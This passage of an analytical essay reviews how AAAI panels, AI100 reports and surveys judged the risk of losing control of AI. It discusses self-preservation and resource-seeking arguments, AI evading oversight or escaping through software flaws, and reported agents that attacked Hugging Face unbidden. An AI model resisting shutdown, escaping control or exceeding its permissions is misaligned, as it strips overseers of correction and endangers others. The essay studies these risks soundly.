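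3. Almost any objective gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gain resources.
4. People would be unable to stop it.

**Specifying objectives.** Conitzer and Russell called the difficulty of specifying objectives the "King Midas problem", after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. The obvious objection is that modern AI, unlike the god who took Midas literally, has learned from human writing that people need food. A developer who can give instructions in ordinary English doesn't have to turn every human value into a formula.

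This objection has some force, and progress in language models has strengthened it. But a system can understand what people mean without acting on it, just as a salesman can understand a customer's interests and ignore them. People also disagree about what they want. Better understanding of English would not settle the questions Conitzer and Russell raised: how a system should weigh the interests of everyone alive and of future generations, whether it should help people who wish to harm others, and how to keep it from manipulating people into wanting things that are easier to provide.

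Myers gave reasons to doubt that developers can rely on testing to catch a system pursuing the wrong objective before it does serious damage. General-purpose AI can do too many things for anyone to test them all, and a system that learns after release may change its behaviour. She also cited Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A model trained to do well on a safety test may learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

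Dignum and Wooldridge's chapter suggests another answer, which is to build AI as a team of separate agents with limited roles. They expected this to make systems more transparent and easier to align, because people could examine each agent and none would need a broad objective. However, agents that cooperate well can also cooperate on something their operators never intended, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Operators must therefore monitor what the agents do together as well as inspect each one.

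**Self-preservation and resources.** A system has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish its task afterwards. This argument also appeared in the 2015 research agenda. Conitzer and Russell called self-preservation and the pursuit of resources "logical necessities", which overstates the case. A system with a small task and a short deadline may have little use for extra resources, and developers can train a system to accept shutdown even if its task is unfinished. A system may also have a reason to preserve itself or acquire resources without being able or inclined to do so.

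Researchers have begun to measure both present and future risks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement, lists abilities that could undermine human control, including evading oversight, persuading people, obtaining money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. According to the statement, evidence for all of these abilities was growing, but AI did not yet have them to a degree that would cause people to lose control, and experts disagreed about how likely a future loss of control was.

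The evidence was stronger a year later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported that researchers had described behaviours that undermine control and agents able to operate very independently in cyberspace. It also reported that some scientists now had "credible fears" that AI systems might soon spread there like an invasive species. This evidence supports the prediction that capable systems will sometimes resist or evade control, though it does not show that almost any objective would make them do so.

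Dietterich, who also sat on the 2025 panel, had argued ten years earlier that engineers could limit a new system's resources and withhold autonomy from systems they did not understand. These precautions would work if everyone took them and the limits held. But companies now sell agents because the agents act without constant supervision, so the people best placed to withhold autonomy have a commercial reason not to.

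Mackworth's chapter argued that an agent which only reads text or watches video cannot learn how to act in the world, because it lacks the common sense that comes from interaction. This could be reassuring, since such an agent might struggle to defeat people who can unplug its computers. But a system that spreads through computer networks can do much of its damage without a body, and Mackworth saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to robots that match or exceed human performance.

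The most sceptical recent evidence comes from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October. It found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but recommended continued monitoring as AI becomes more autonomous. The review and the second Singapore statement came out within about two months of each other and differ partly in emphasis. There is now evidence for individual abilities and behaviours that could contribute to loss of control, but the complete sequence, ending with people unable to recover control, is still a forecast.

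Conitzer and Russell did not say how probable each step was, beyond "very likely" for the second. Readers who have a fairly ordinary disagreement about each step can differ by a factor of fifty about the danger. If a reader gives each step an 80% chance of being true when the earlier steps are, the whole argument has about a 41% chance of holding. If a reader gives each step 30%, that chance falls below 1%.

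Rejecting the argument would not rule out other ways of losing control of AI. The second Singapore statement mentions people deliberately releasing highly autonomous AI, and AI systems gradually acquiring more and more economic, cultural and political influence. A deliberate release requires no mistake in specifying objectives, and AI could gain influence gradually without any single system resisting shutdown.

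### Whether talk of catastrophe diverts attention

Some researchers who study present harms distrust talk of extinction. They think AI companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work look more important and to draw attention away from damage they are already doing. Conitzer and Russell reported this view, citing an article by the economist Daron Acemoglu.

Conitzer and Russell replied that one could reasonably wonder whether a company benefits from a story in which its product ends humanity. That doubt is fair, since such a story invites regulation and frightens customers, but a milder version may well be profitable. Fortune (2025) reported that predictions of imminent AGI helped justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy, and that company heads had sometimes accompanied their claims with warnings about the danger. Investors may take such warnings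 as a sign that the technology is powerful enough to be valuable.

A company's motive for repeating a warning is poor evidence about whether the warning is true. A tobacco company would have a commercial reason to publicise the dangers of a rival product, but those dangers could still be real. Conitzer and Russell also noted that a good number of academics with no AI product to sell signed the pause letter, which a commercial motive does not explain.

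They conceded part of the objection, agreeing that people may give up on preventing catastrophe if they come to see it as inevitable, and that present harms deserve attention whatever happens later. They also argued that an "artificial schism" between the two groups would help neither. Both groups had long campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons, which kill people now and could become harder to control as AI improves.

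A stronger version of the diversion argument can be made from regulators' limited staff and money, without accusing companies of anything. Overestimating the risk from uncontrolled AI could take those resources from work on harms that are more immediate and easier to measure. The October 2026 review makes this point and shows that governments already have different priorities. South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

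Conitzer and Russell's appeal for unity does not fully answer this version of the objection. A regulator with money for one more specialist may have to choose between someone who audits hiring software and someone who tests whether models evade shutdown, and their chapter offers no method for choosing. The objection also applies in reverse, because a regulator who underestimates a catastrophe will spend too much on smaller harms. The chapter contains no data on budgets or public attention that could settle the factual question of whether concern about one risk reduces concern about the other.

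### What the AGI chapter found missing

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panelists found in their AGI chapter that the field had no formal definition of AGI and no agreed test for it. They thought current AI struggled with long-term planning and with cause and effect, could not keep learning, lacked a human-like memory for past events, and had a poor grasp of physical reality. But they saw great promise in specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

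These gaps bear on the fourth step of the loss-of-control argument. A system that cannot plan far ahead, learn from failure or remember its earlier attempts would struggle to outwit its operators for long. But researchers are trying to fill these gaps, and success would make AI both more useful and harder to contain.

Russell shared the doubts about current methods while warning about more capable AI. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he said that since GPT-4 the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive". He objected that the models were large feedforward circuits, in which information passes from input to output without looping back. He thought such circuits represented many concepts only in pieces, as a "glorified lookup table", so they needed vast amounts of data and still had gaps. As an example, he said ordinary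 players could easily beat supposedly superhuman programs at Go.

Russell's two positions are consistent. The argument about loss of control applies to any machine more capable than people, however it is built, so someone can think the current method will fail and still want to solve the control problem before another method succeeds. The gaps he described also would not make a powerful system safe, because a machine that excels at most tasks but fails unexpectedly at others could be especially hard to supervise.

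Rossi also thought that larger models would not be enough. In *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, she told Brodsky that AI could solve difficult Olympiad mathematics and still fail at simple arithmetic. She suggested combining a language model with a separate component that uses explicit rules to check its logic. If that approach led to AGI, the checking component might be easier to verify than a neural network, but the system would still need the right objective. Rossi was wary of the term AGI and wanted AI to support people's intelligence without replacing it.

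About three-quarters of the members surveyed doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI, and press coverage focused on this finding. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the doubt to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, conflating the panelists with the survey respondents. Live Science's headline used the phrase "dead end". Readers of this coverage could easily miss that the report also contained an argument for taking loss of control seriously.

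AI has become far more capable since then, and Russell's description of the gains as incremental has not held up. Doubts about scaling were a poor guide to how quickly the field as a whole would advance. The improvement does not show that scaling alone was enough, because companies also changed how they trained models to reason.

### Brooks on hype

Brooks's chapter is about false beliefs in general and does not discuss the argument for loss of control. He wrote that AI had gone through repeated hype cycles since 1956, but that generative AI was the first to reach most of the world's population, who could not judge the claims. He likened the way people now talk about "AI" to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and container ships, a comparison he borrowed from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Almost any general statement about vehicles would then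 be false for most of them.

Exaggeration can also do harm. Brooks described social scientists who studied new careers for truck drivers because forecasters had wrongly predicted that self-driving trucks would soon replace them. A government preparing for superintelligence could waste effort in the same way if its forecasts were wrong. The comparison is incomplete, however, because the premature research on truck drivers wasted some money, whereas preparing too late for superintelligence could lead to an irreversible catastrophe.

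Brooks complained that many of the unrealistic public statements about AI came from people new to the field, and he wanted veterans to act as "honest brokers". That complaint doesn't apply to Russell or Bengio, who had spent decades in AI. Brooks also cited a study by Fast and Horvitz of thirty years of press coverage, which found that articles were consistently more hopeful than pessimistic, but that concern about loss of control was growing.

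He reported the consultancy Gartner's estimate that enthusiasm for generative AI had passed its peak by November 2024. The technology's capabilities nevertheless kept rising, so sceptics need to check predictions of disappointment as carefully as predictions of success.

### Where the chapters disagree

The panelists disagreed more about what deserved attention in 2025 than about whether machines could one day surpass people. Conitzer and Russell thought some futuristic ideas were "no longer futuristic" and wanted research on warning signs of AI escape. Brooks thought the public already believed too much about AI. Dignum and Wooldridge worried that turning language models into agents might produce needlessly complicated and expensive systems, though they too listed safety among the problems to solve.

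The report leaves these differences unresolved. A policymaker could quote Conitzer and Russell to support urgent work on control, or Brooks to support lower expectations, and cite the same AAAI panel for both. The two recommendations conflict only if lower expectations of current AI are used to justify postponing safety research. Lower expectations need not delay this work, since research that takes many years should start well before the systems that require it are built.

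AAAI continued the discussion in public with a video on AGI, which appeared on 12 December 2025 and featured Hoos, Horvitz and Russell, with Rossi as moderator. The recording probably dates from six months earlier, because UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence 6/16* (2025) announced a live AAAI webinar with the same four people for 16 June. The webinar was advertised as offering "balanced perspectives" on AGI's potential and the serious questions it raised. The three speakers had approached the subject differently. Horvitz had chaired the sceptical panel of 2008–2009, Russell had co-written the case for loss of control, and Hoos had helped to write the chapter that defended formal guarantees.

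A second video, on perception and reality, followed in January. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists the participants as Brooks, Dietterich, Peter Stone and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who had not been on the 2025 panel. Russell and Brooks, whose chapters differed most in emphasis, did not appear together in either video.

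## The AI100 reports of 2016, 2021 and 2026

Every five years, AI100, a study hosted at Stanford, asks a new panel of researchers to assess AI. In 2016 the first panel saw no imminent threat to humanity, and in 2021 the second considered worries about superintelligent machines premature. The third panel reported in November 2026 that risks people had once dismissed as pure science fiction were emerging.

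The panels had mostly different members, the 2016 panel worked from a different question, and AI improved enormously between 2021 and 2026, so the differences between the reports may not mean that the profession changed its mind.

### A Stanford study that began at AAAI

In a founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (2014), Eric Horvitz described how AI100 grew out of the 2008–2009 AAAI panel he had commissioned. He thought many of the subjects the panel had raised were too large for a single study. A programme lasting a century could keep an archive, look further ahead and return to the same problems as AI changed.

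Horvitz decided that a university would be the most stable host for the study. He approached colleagues at Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted his proposal that June. He valued Stanford's strength in ethics, law, psychology and medicine as well as in computer science. A gift from Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funds the study, according to ActuIA.

Under the memo, AAAI has no part in choosing AI100's panels or approving their reports. A standing committee with rotating members recruits each panel, which then works for about a year. The committee can also set terms of reference and order special studies between the regular reports. AI100's findings are therefore the opinions of a selected group, like those of an AAAI presidential panel, and no society has adopted them.

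Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now administers the study. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who served on the 2008–2009 AAAI panel, chairs the standing committee. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), each panel gives new answers to the same standing questions. This practice began with the second report. The 2021 panel answered 14 questions, and the 2026 panel answered 12 standing questions and added two "deep dives" on particular subjects.

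Fixed questions make the later reports easier to compare. If two panels answer the same question differently, the difference must come from the panelists, the state of AI or the panels' wording.

### What Horvitz asked about loss of control

The memo suggests 18 topics, including loss of control. Horvitz described two ways people might lose control of a superintelligence, through a slow, "insidious" course of refinement or through a rapid rise towards a singularity. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might happen, and what research would help people understand them or make them less likely. Under a separate heading on safety, he asked whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act and then turn to a person for help.

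These questions were more open than the 2009 panel's advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. But Horvitz also treated fear of AI as a problem in itself. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. He said studies could reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by recommending precautions. He did not mention that a study might show the danger to be greater than people thought.

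Horvitz also worried that premature anxiety could slow or stop useful research. He argued that hospitals, schools and transport systems were slow to adopt AI that already worked, and that the delay cost money and led to deaths. He expected these losses to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised about AI.

That comparison works for ordinary software. For example, a hospital can estimate how many patients a better diagnostic tool would have saved and weigh that number against the tool's mistakes. The comparison works less well for an irreversible catastrophe, because just one could outweigh all the benefits that delay had postponed.

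### 2016: no imminent threat

Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, appeared in September 2016. The standing committee had asked the 17 panelists how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, so they wrote mainly about subjects such as transport, healthcare, education and policing.

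The 2016 study panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. ActuIA later summarised the panel's view as saying that AI was far from the machines of science fiction.

The word "imminent" limits the claim, so someone who feared superintelligence but expected it in 2060 could have agreed. But the panelists also wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Slow progress up to 2016 could not establish that such robots would probably never be possible.

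Stuart Russell objected to that sentence in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He complained that the panel had offered no argument for it, and compared the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

A defender of the panel could read the sentence more narrowly, as a remark about humanoid robot armies in films. It is then much less surprising, but it also has little bearing on long-term risk, since a program that escapes control does not need a robot body. Russell's complaint about the missing argument holds on either reading. The 2009 AAAI panel also gave no argument when it judged an intelligence explosion unlikely, and at least five of the 2016 panelists, including Stone, had served on it. The 2016 report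 is therefore not fully independent confirmation of the earlier scepticism.

### 2021: incompetent machines

Michael Littman chaired the second panel, which produced *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). In 2015, he had called the idea of machines enslaving humanity "purely science fiction." The panel's 17 members came from computer science, public policy, psychology, sociology and other fields, according to Stanford HAI.

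One standing question was about the most pressing dangers of AI. The panelists began their answer with "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can solve any problem, when it is only a tool. They also discussed courts and other authorities that judge individuals by statistical prediction, disinformation that threatens democracy, and discrimination in medicine. GeekWire's coverage of the report also listed faked images and video, bots that manipulate public opinion, and systems that invade privacy by combining data from several sources.

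All of these dangers can arise from weak AI. If a hospital relies on a program that performs badly for some groups of patients, the program's errors and the doctors' trust in it can harm those patients. The Conversation summarised the main concern as incompetent machines of inferior intelligence rather than malevolent machines of superior intelligence. It also reported that the panel considered worries about superintelligence, and about mass unemployment from automation, "still premature" because they required AI far more capable than any available.

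The statement about capability was correct in 2021, but whether worry is premature also depends on how soon such AI might exist and whether people would be ready for it. A danger ten years away is not too early to worry about if the remedy takes twenty years.

"Premature" was nevertheless milder than Littman's own phrase of 2015 and the 2016 report's suggestion that superhuman robots were probably impossible, because a premature worry may later prove justified.

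### 2026: risks that no longer seem like fiction

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who had co-chaired the chapter on agents in AAAI's 2025 report, led a panel of 12. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) lists Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker among the members. *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (idw, 2026) lists three others who work in Germany, Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan.

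The panel condensed its findings into 12 takeaways, which Smith (2026) reproduced in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. In the tenth, the panel wrote that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. Like Conitzer and Russell in AAAI's report the year before, the panelists put new and existing risks together without asking readers to choose between them.

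The tenth takeaway does not name the risks it refers to. Those on cybersecurity and military AI describe two dangers that could qualify.

The panel called cybersecurity a major area of risk for the abuse of AI, and also a possible area in which "powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". A criminal who uses AI to break into a bank is abusing it, but an AI system that breaks in without anyone asking it to is much closer to loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are an example of the second case, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target.

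Constantin reports that the panel observed that AI systems have found serious security flaws in code. A company can use the same system to find and repair its own flaws. But this ability also removes one reason for calm in 2009, when it was hard to see how a program could get out of the computers that held it. A program that can find unknown flaws in software could plausibly use them to escape.

The AAAI panel of 2008–2009 had foreseen the criminal part of this problem, and Horvitz repeated its warning in his 2014 memo, calling the problem "criminal AI". The panel's forecast about misuse has proved more accurate than its reassurance about control.

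The 2026 panel wrote that AI in warfare had gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation" to a transformative force in active conflicts. The danger from military AI does not depend on humans losing control of it. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz had asked what new kinds of autonomy competing armies might develop.

None of the 12 takeaways mentions extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. They show that the panel took some formerly speculative risks seriously, but they don't show that AI100 now expects a catastrophe.

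The panel found that a small number of American and Chinese actors develop the most advanced AI and that the public has had little say. It also found that governments increasingly treat AI governance as a matter of national security and have reached little agreement on it. A country that detected a dangerous system abroad would therefore have few agreed procedures for dealing with it.

Stanford HAI also listed a Financial Times article of 18 November by the report's authors. "The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'" argued that society must treat the deployment of AI as a collective choice, not a technological inevitability. At the BCS panel in 2023, Hadrien Pouget had raised a similar worry about handing tasks over to AI.

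The panelists were skeptical of several of the AI industry's promises, so their warnings are hard to dismiss as advertising. They thought that scaling was meeting limits of data and computing power, found no sign of AI's economic effects in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way".

### Why the three answers differ

The table puts the statements side by side.

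| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Peter Stone | Michael Littman | Michael Wooldridge |
| Panelists | 17 | 17 | 12 |
| Task | AI's effects on a typical North American city by 2030 | Standing questions, including one on the most pressing dangers | Standing questions, compared with the 2021 answers |
| On catastrophic risk | No imminent threat; superhuman robots probably impossible | Worry about superintelligence is premature | Risks once seen as science fiction are emerging |
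| Most relevant reason | No machines with lasting goals of their own | Superintelligence would need far more capable AI | Dangers in cybersecurity; AI already used in war |

Progress in AI could explain most of the change in the reports' positions. "Imminent" and "premature" are both claims about timing, which can be right one year and wrong five years later. A researcher who believed throughout that only very capable AI would be dangerous could have accepted both the 2021 and 2026 statements when each appeared. The exception is the 2016 remark that superhuman robots were probably impossible, because progress in AI is evidence against it.

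Researchers did revise their judgement of how fast AI would improve. In 2021, AI100 described its panelists' "insider's" perspective as one of two features that made the study unique. In 2026, Stanford HAI advertised a talk by Wooldridge on why "the field's own insiders" had underestimated how much progress would come from scaling the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. The 2026 panel likewise wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be.

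This admission weakens the 2021 answer more than any incident does. Calling a worry premature requires a forecast of when it will become timely, and the forecasters had misjudged the main cause of progress. Insiders know what current systems can do, but this did not enable them to predict what the same design could do with far more data and computing power.

The change of panelists may have mattered too. Toby Walsh, whom Smith listed as a co-author of the 2021 report, returned in 2026, but the chair and most of the panel were new. The 2021 panel included philosophers, sociologists and lawyers, and its answer on dangers concentrated on justice, democracy and discrimination, which such scholars know well. Flek and Gurevych, on the 2026 panel, study how computers process language and may have been quicker to notice what language models could do. This is a guess, because the panels published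 joint answers. Only a survey that asked the same people the same questions in both years could show whether opinions had changed or the difference came from the new membership.

Differences in the panels' tasks explain part of the contrast with 2016. A panel that has to describe city life 14 years ahead has little reason to discuss superintelligence at length. Task differences explain much less of the contrast between 2021 and 2026, when both panels worked from standing questions. Even so, a question about "pressing" dangers tends to draw answers about harms that are already happening. A panelist who believed superintelligence was the greatest danger could still leave it out of an answer about the most urgent ones.

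The wording also makes the shift look larger than it may be. "Emerging" can describe anything from a laboratory result to widespread damage, and "once seen as pure science fiction" does not specify who saw the risks that way. The phrase accurately describes Littman's view in 2015, but not the view of AI researchers in general. Russell and McAllester, for example, never saw the risks as pure science fiction.

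The reports can also go out of date during the five years between them, which better wording would not solve. The 2021 report came out 14 months before ChatGPT, and its verdict on superintelligence remained AI100's most recent panel verdict on the subject for another four years. Horvitz's plan allows for special studies in between, which could correct a judgement sooner. Wooldridge's panel wrote that its own report "will be out of date by the time you read it", and expected the next five years to bring as many surprises as the last five if the pace continued. The 2026 report is therefore weak reassurance about any danger it leaves out, especially in the last years before its successor, due in 2031.

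## What AAAI members and fellows told surveys

AAAI's panels record the views of a few dozen invited researchers. Two surveys included more people, with replies from 80 AAAI fellows in 2016 and from 475 people in the association's wider community for the 2025 report. Most of the fellows expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. In 2025, most respondents to the AGI questions doubted that scaling would produce AGI, and most also opposed halting research. Neither survey appears to have asked whether AI might cause human extinction or escape human control, so they don't show how many AAAI members worry about those outcomes.

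### Etzioni's poll of fellows

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI and later sat on AAAI's 2025 panel, objected to the evidence in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had cited a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, which drew 170 replies. Walsh (2017) explained in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* why the survey's results might not represent the field. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, and they tended to expect human-level machines sooner than the other respondents.

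Etzioni therefore surveyed AAAI's fellows, whom the association honours for significant contributions to AI, usually made over at least ten years. In March 2016 AAAI sent his anonymous survey to 193 of them, and 80 replied (41%), including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reproduces the only question, in which Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought we would achieve it.

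| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The fellows were right about the first ten years, which ended in March 2026 without such a system. The most popular answer is hard to interpret because it covers both a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 and one who expected it in 2500.

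Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

### Whether a distant date means no concern

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine that autumn. They pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about any threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, while publicly warning about loss of control. Bostrom also thought superintelligence might arrive later than the researchers in his own surveys expected.

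Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell compared the risk from superintelligence to climate change, where much of the expected damage is also decades away but few people would call that a reason to ignore it. They added that Etzioni could as easily have written that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable, since only a quarter of the AAAI fellows he surveyed had answered "never" when asked when it would be achieved.

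Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that an engineer who studies meltdowns is not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity. Bostrom himself expected enormous benefits if people succeeded in controlling AI.

They were right that the poll could not support its headline. Only the 20 fellows who answered "never" gave a reply that implies little concern about superintelligence, and even they might have feared a less capable system with access to weapons or financial markets. Still, when superintelligence is expected matters for deciding what to do first. A researcher who expects it in a century may think the danger is real but leave most of the work to later people who will know what the machines are like.

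Dafoe and Russell cited better but still limited evidence from Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The 15% figure also covers both existential catastrophe and outcomes that are merely worse than having no human-level AI.

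In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and said his article had offered data that nobody else had. He was right about the fellows' forecasts, but he had collected no data on their fears.

### What conference authors expected in 2017

In January and February 2017, Toby Walsh put a more precise question to 200 authors from two AI conferences (AAAI's own and IJCAI), 101 robotics experts, and several hundred readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. He asked by what year they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a much lower threshold than Bostrom's superintelligence.

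| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference authors | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of the article | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The table gives each group's median answer. Asking for three dates separates when a researcher expects the technology from how sure they are, which Etzioni's question had combined. The typical AI author thought such a machine was probably over forty years away, but gave it a 10% chance of arriving within 18 years. Someone planning for a catastrophe would care about the second answer at least as much as the first.

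Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared, and that researchers should do more to manage the public's expectations. His advice resembled that of the 2009 panel, which had wanted scientists to reassure people outside the field. Walsh's advice assumed that experts forecast AI better than lay people do. The 2026 AI100 panel admitted that few people had predicted where AI would be, which gives reason to doubt that assumption, at least for the period since 2017.

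### Who answered the 2025 survey

Francesca Rossi wanted her panel's report to include the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so AAAI sent out a questionnaire on the report's topics. Most of the 475 respondents were academics, and just over half were North American. According to AAAI, 19% worked in corporate research, 20% came from Asia and 19% from Europe. The report's introduction does not include the number of people who received the questionnaire, so readers cannot calculate a response rate to compare with the 41% for Etzioni's poll. The "community" may also include people who are not paying AAAI members.

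About 55% of respondents chose to answer on reasoning, 36% on the public perception of AI, and 31% on embodied AI, the study of machines that act in the physical world. People seem to have picked subjects close to their own work. Of those who answered on embodied AI, 74% called it at least somewhat relevant to their research, far more than one would expect from AI researchers in general.

### AGI: against a halt, and against private ownership

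The best-known result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo and Brookings, an American think tank, presented this as a share of all 475 respondents, but it is much more likely to be a share of those who chose the AGI questions. If about as many people chose AGI as chose the topics with known figures, 150 to 260 people answered, and roughly 110 to 200 of them doubted that scaling would produce AGI.

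RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reported that 84% of respondents considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI. Among those who answered the question on reasoning, 61.8% thought that to reason as well as a person, a system would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

When asked about priorities, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. The report described this as a "significant lack of consensus on AGI as the primary goal", a phrase quoted by the AI safety researcher Teun van der Weij. The question may have made the first option too easy to choose, because hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. A researcher who thought AGI would bring great benefits at little risk could have picked either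 answer.

According to The Decoder, 70% of respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place. The AAAI leaders' 2023 letter had not supported a pause either. Someone seriously concerned about AI, even about extinction, could still oppose a halt solely because they thought it would be unenforceable. RTInsights noted that some respondents thought it would be, which was also BCS's main objection to the pause letter.

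Of the respondents, 82% said that AGI developed by private companies should be publicly owned, which goes well beyond the leaders' letter. The Decoder described this as public control, which is weaker, since a government can control a company through regulation without owning anything it makes. Academics heavily outnumbered company researchers in the survey, which may have made this answer more popular than it would be across the field.

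### Ethics and safety: misinformation first

When respondents named the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% chose misinformation, 58.75% privacy and 49.38% responsibility. AI already causes these harms, which overlap with the concerns in ACM's policy statements. AAAI did not publish the full list of options, so readers cannot tell whether loss of control was an option.

Majorities of respondents favoured education (74.38%), technical research (71.88%) and regulation (60.62%) as remedies, and 85.5% stressed work across disciplines. A smaller majority (57.86%) saw a lack of resources for AI ethics research. In written comments, some respondents asked for legal accountability and enforceable safety standards. Others thought AI ethics was too vague and too political to achieve much, and one teacher complained that students graduated and did "exactly the opposite of what the world needs right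 now".

On the dispute over present and future risks, 55.63% of respondents thought that the people working on immediate harms and those working on long-term questions should coordinate better. Conitzer and Russell made the same appeal in their chapter. The survey gives them some support, but the result is far from a consensus.

Answers on other topics show that respondents doubted whether anyone could yet establish that AI was reliable:

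- On evaluation, 75% agreed that a lack of rigour was holding back AI research, and 40% named the shortage of suitable methods as the biggest difficulty.
- On factuality and trustworthiness, around 60% rejected the idea that researchers would soon solve either problem.
- On agents, 59.28% were concerned that people cannot interpret what language models do, and 50.9% about security.

Almost 60% of those who answered on agents also cited "misalignment", which here meant a mismatch between a language model's general knowledge and the needs of a particular system. This has little to do with alignment as safety researchers use the word.

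### How many people stand behind a percentage

AAAI did not say how many people answered the ethics and safety questions, but readers can work it out from the percentages. A share such as 49.38% has to come from a whole number of people, and few sample sizes can produce it. A sample of 160 can, because 79 divided by 160 is 49.375%, while a sample of 100 would produce only whole percentages. The table applies the same test to the other answers.

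| Answer | Published share | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Joint conferences would help the two communities | 76.25% | 122 of 160 |
| Misinformation is a pressing challenge | 75% | 120 of 160 |
| Education is a key strategy | 74.38% | 119 of 160 |
| Technical research is a key strategy | 71.88% | 115 of 160 |
| The topic is relevant to my research | 67.5% | 108 of 160 |
| Multidisciplinary education would help | 64.38% | 103 of 160 |
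| Regulation is a key strategy | 60.62% | 97 of 160 |
| Privacy is a pressing challenge | 58.75% | 94 of 160 |
| The two communities should coordinate | 55.63% | 89 of 160 |
| Responsibility is a pressing challenge | 49.38% | 79 of 160 |
| Multidisciplinary approaches matter | 85.5% | 136 of 159 |
| Ethics research lacks resources | 57.86% | 92 of 159 |

The last two shares don't fit 160 but do fit 159, as they would if one person had skipped those questions. AAAI did not publish this sample size, which is inferred from the percentages. A sample of 320 would also produce the first ten shares, but only if all ten counts were even, which is very unlikely. The published shares on agents fit a sample of 167 in the same way. About 160 people is a third of the 475 respondents, close to the proportions that chose embodied AI and public perception.

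A sample of 160 brings a fair amount of random error. If AAAI had drawn the 160 at random from a large population, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

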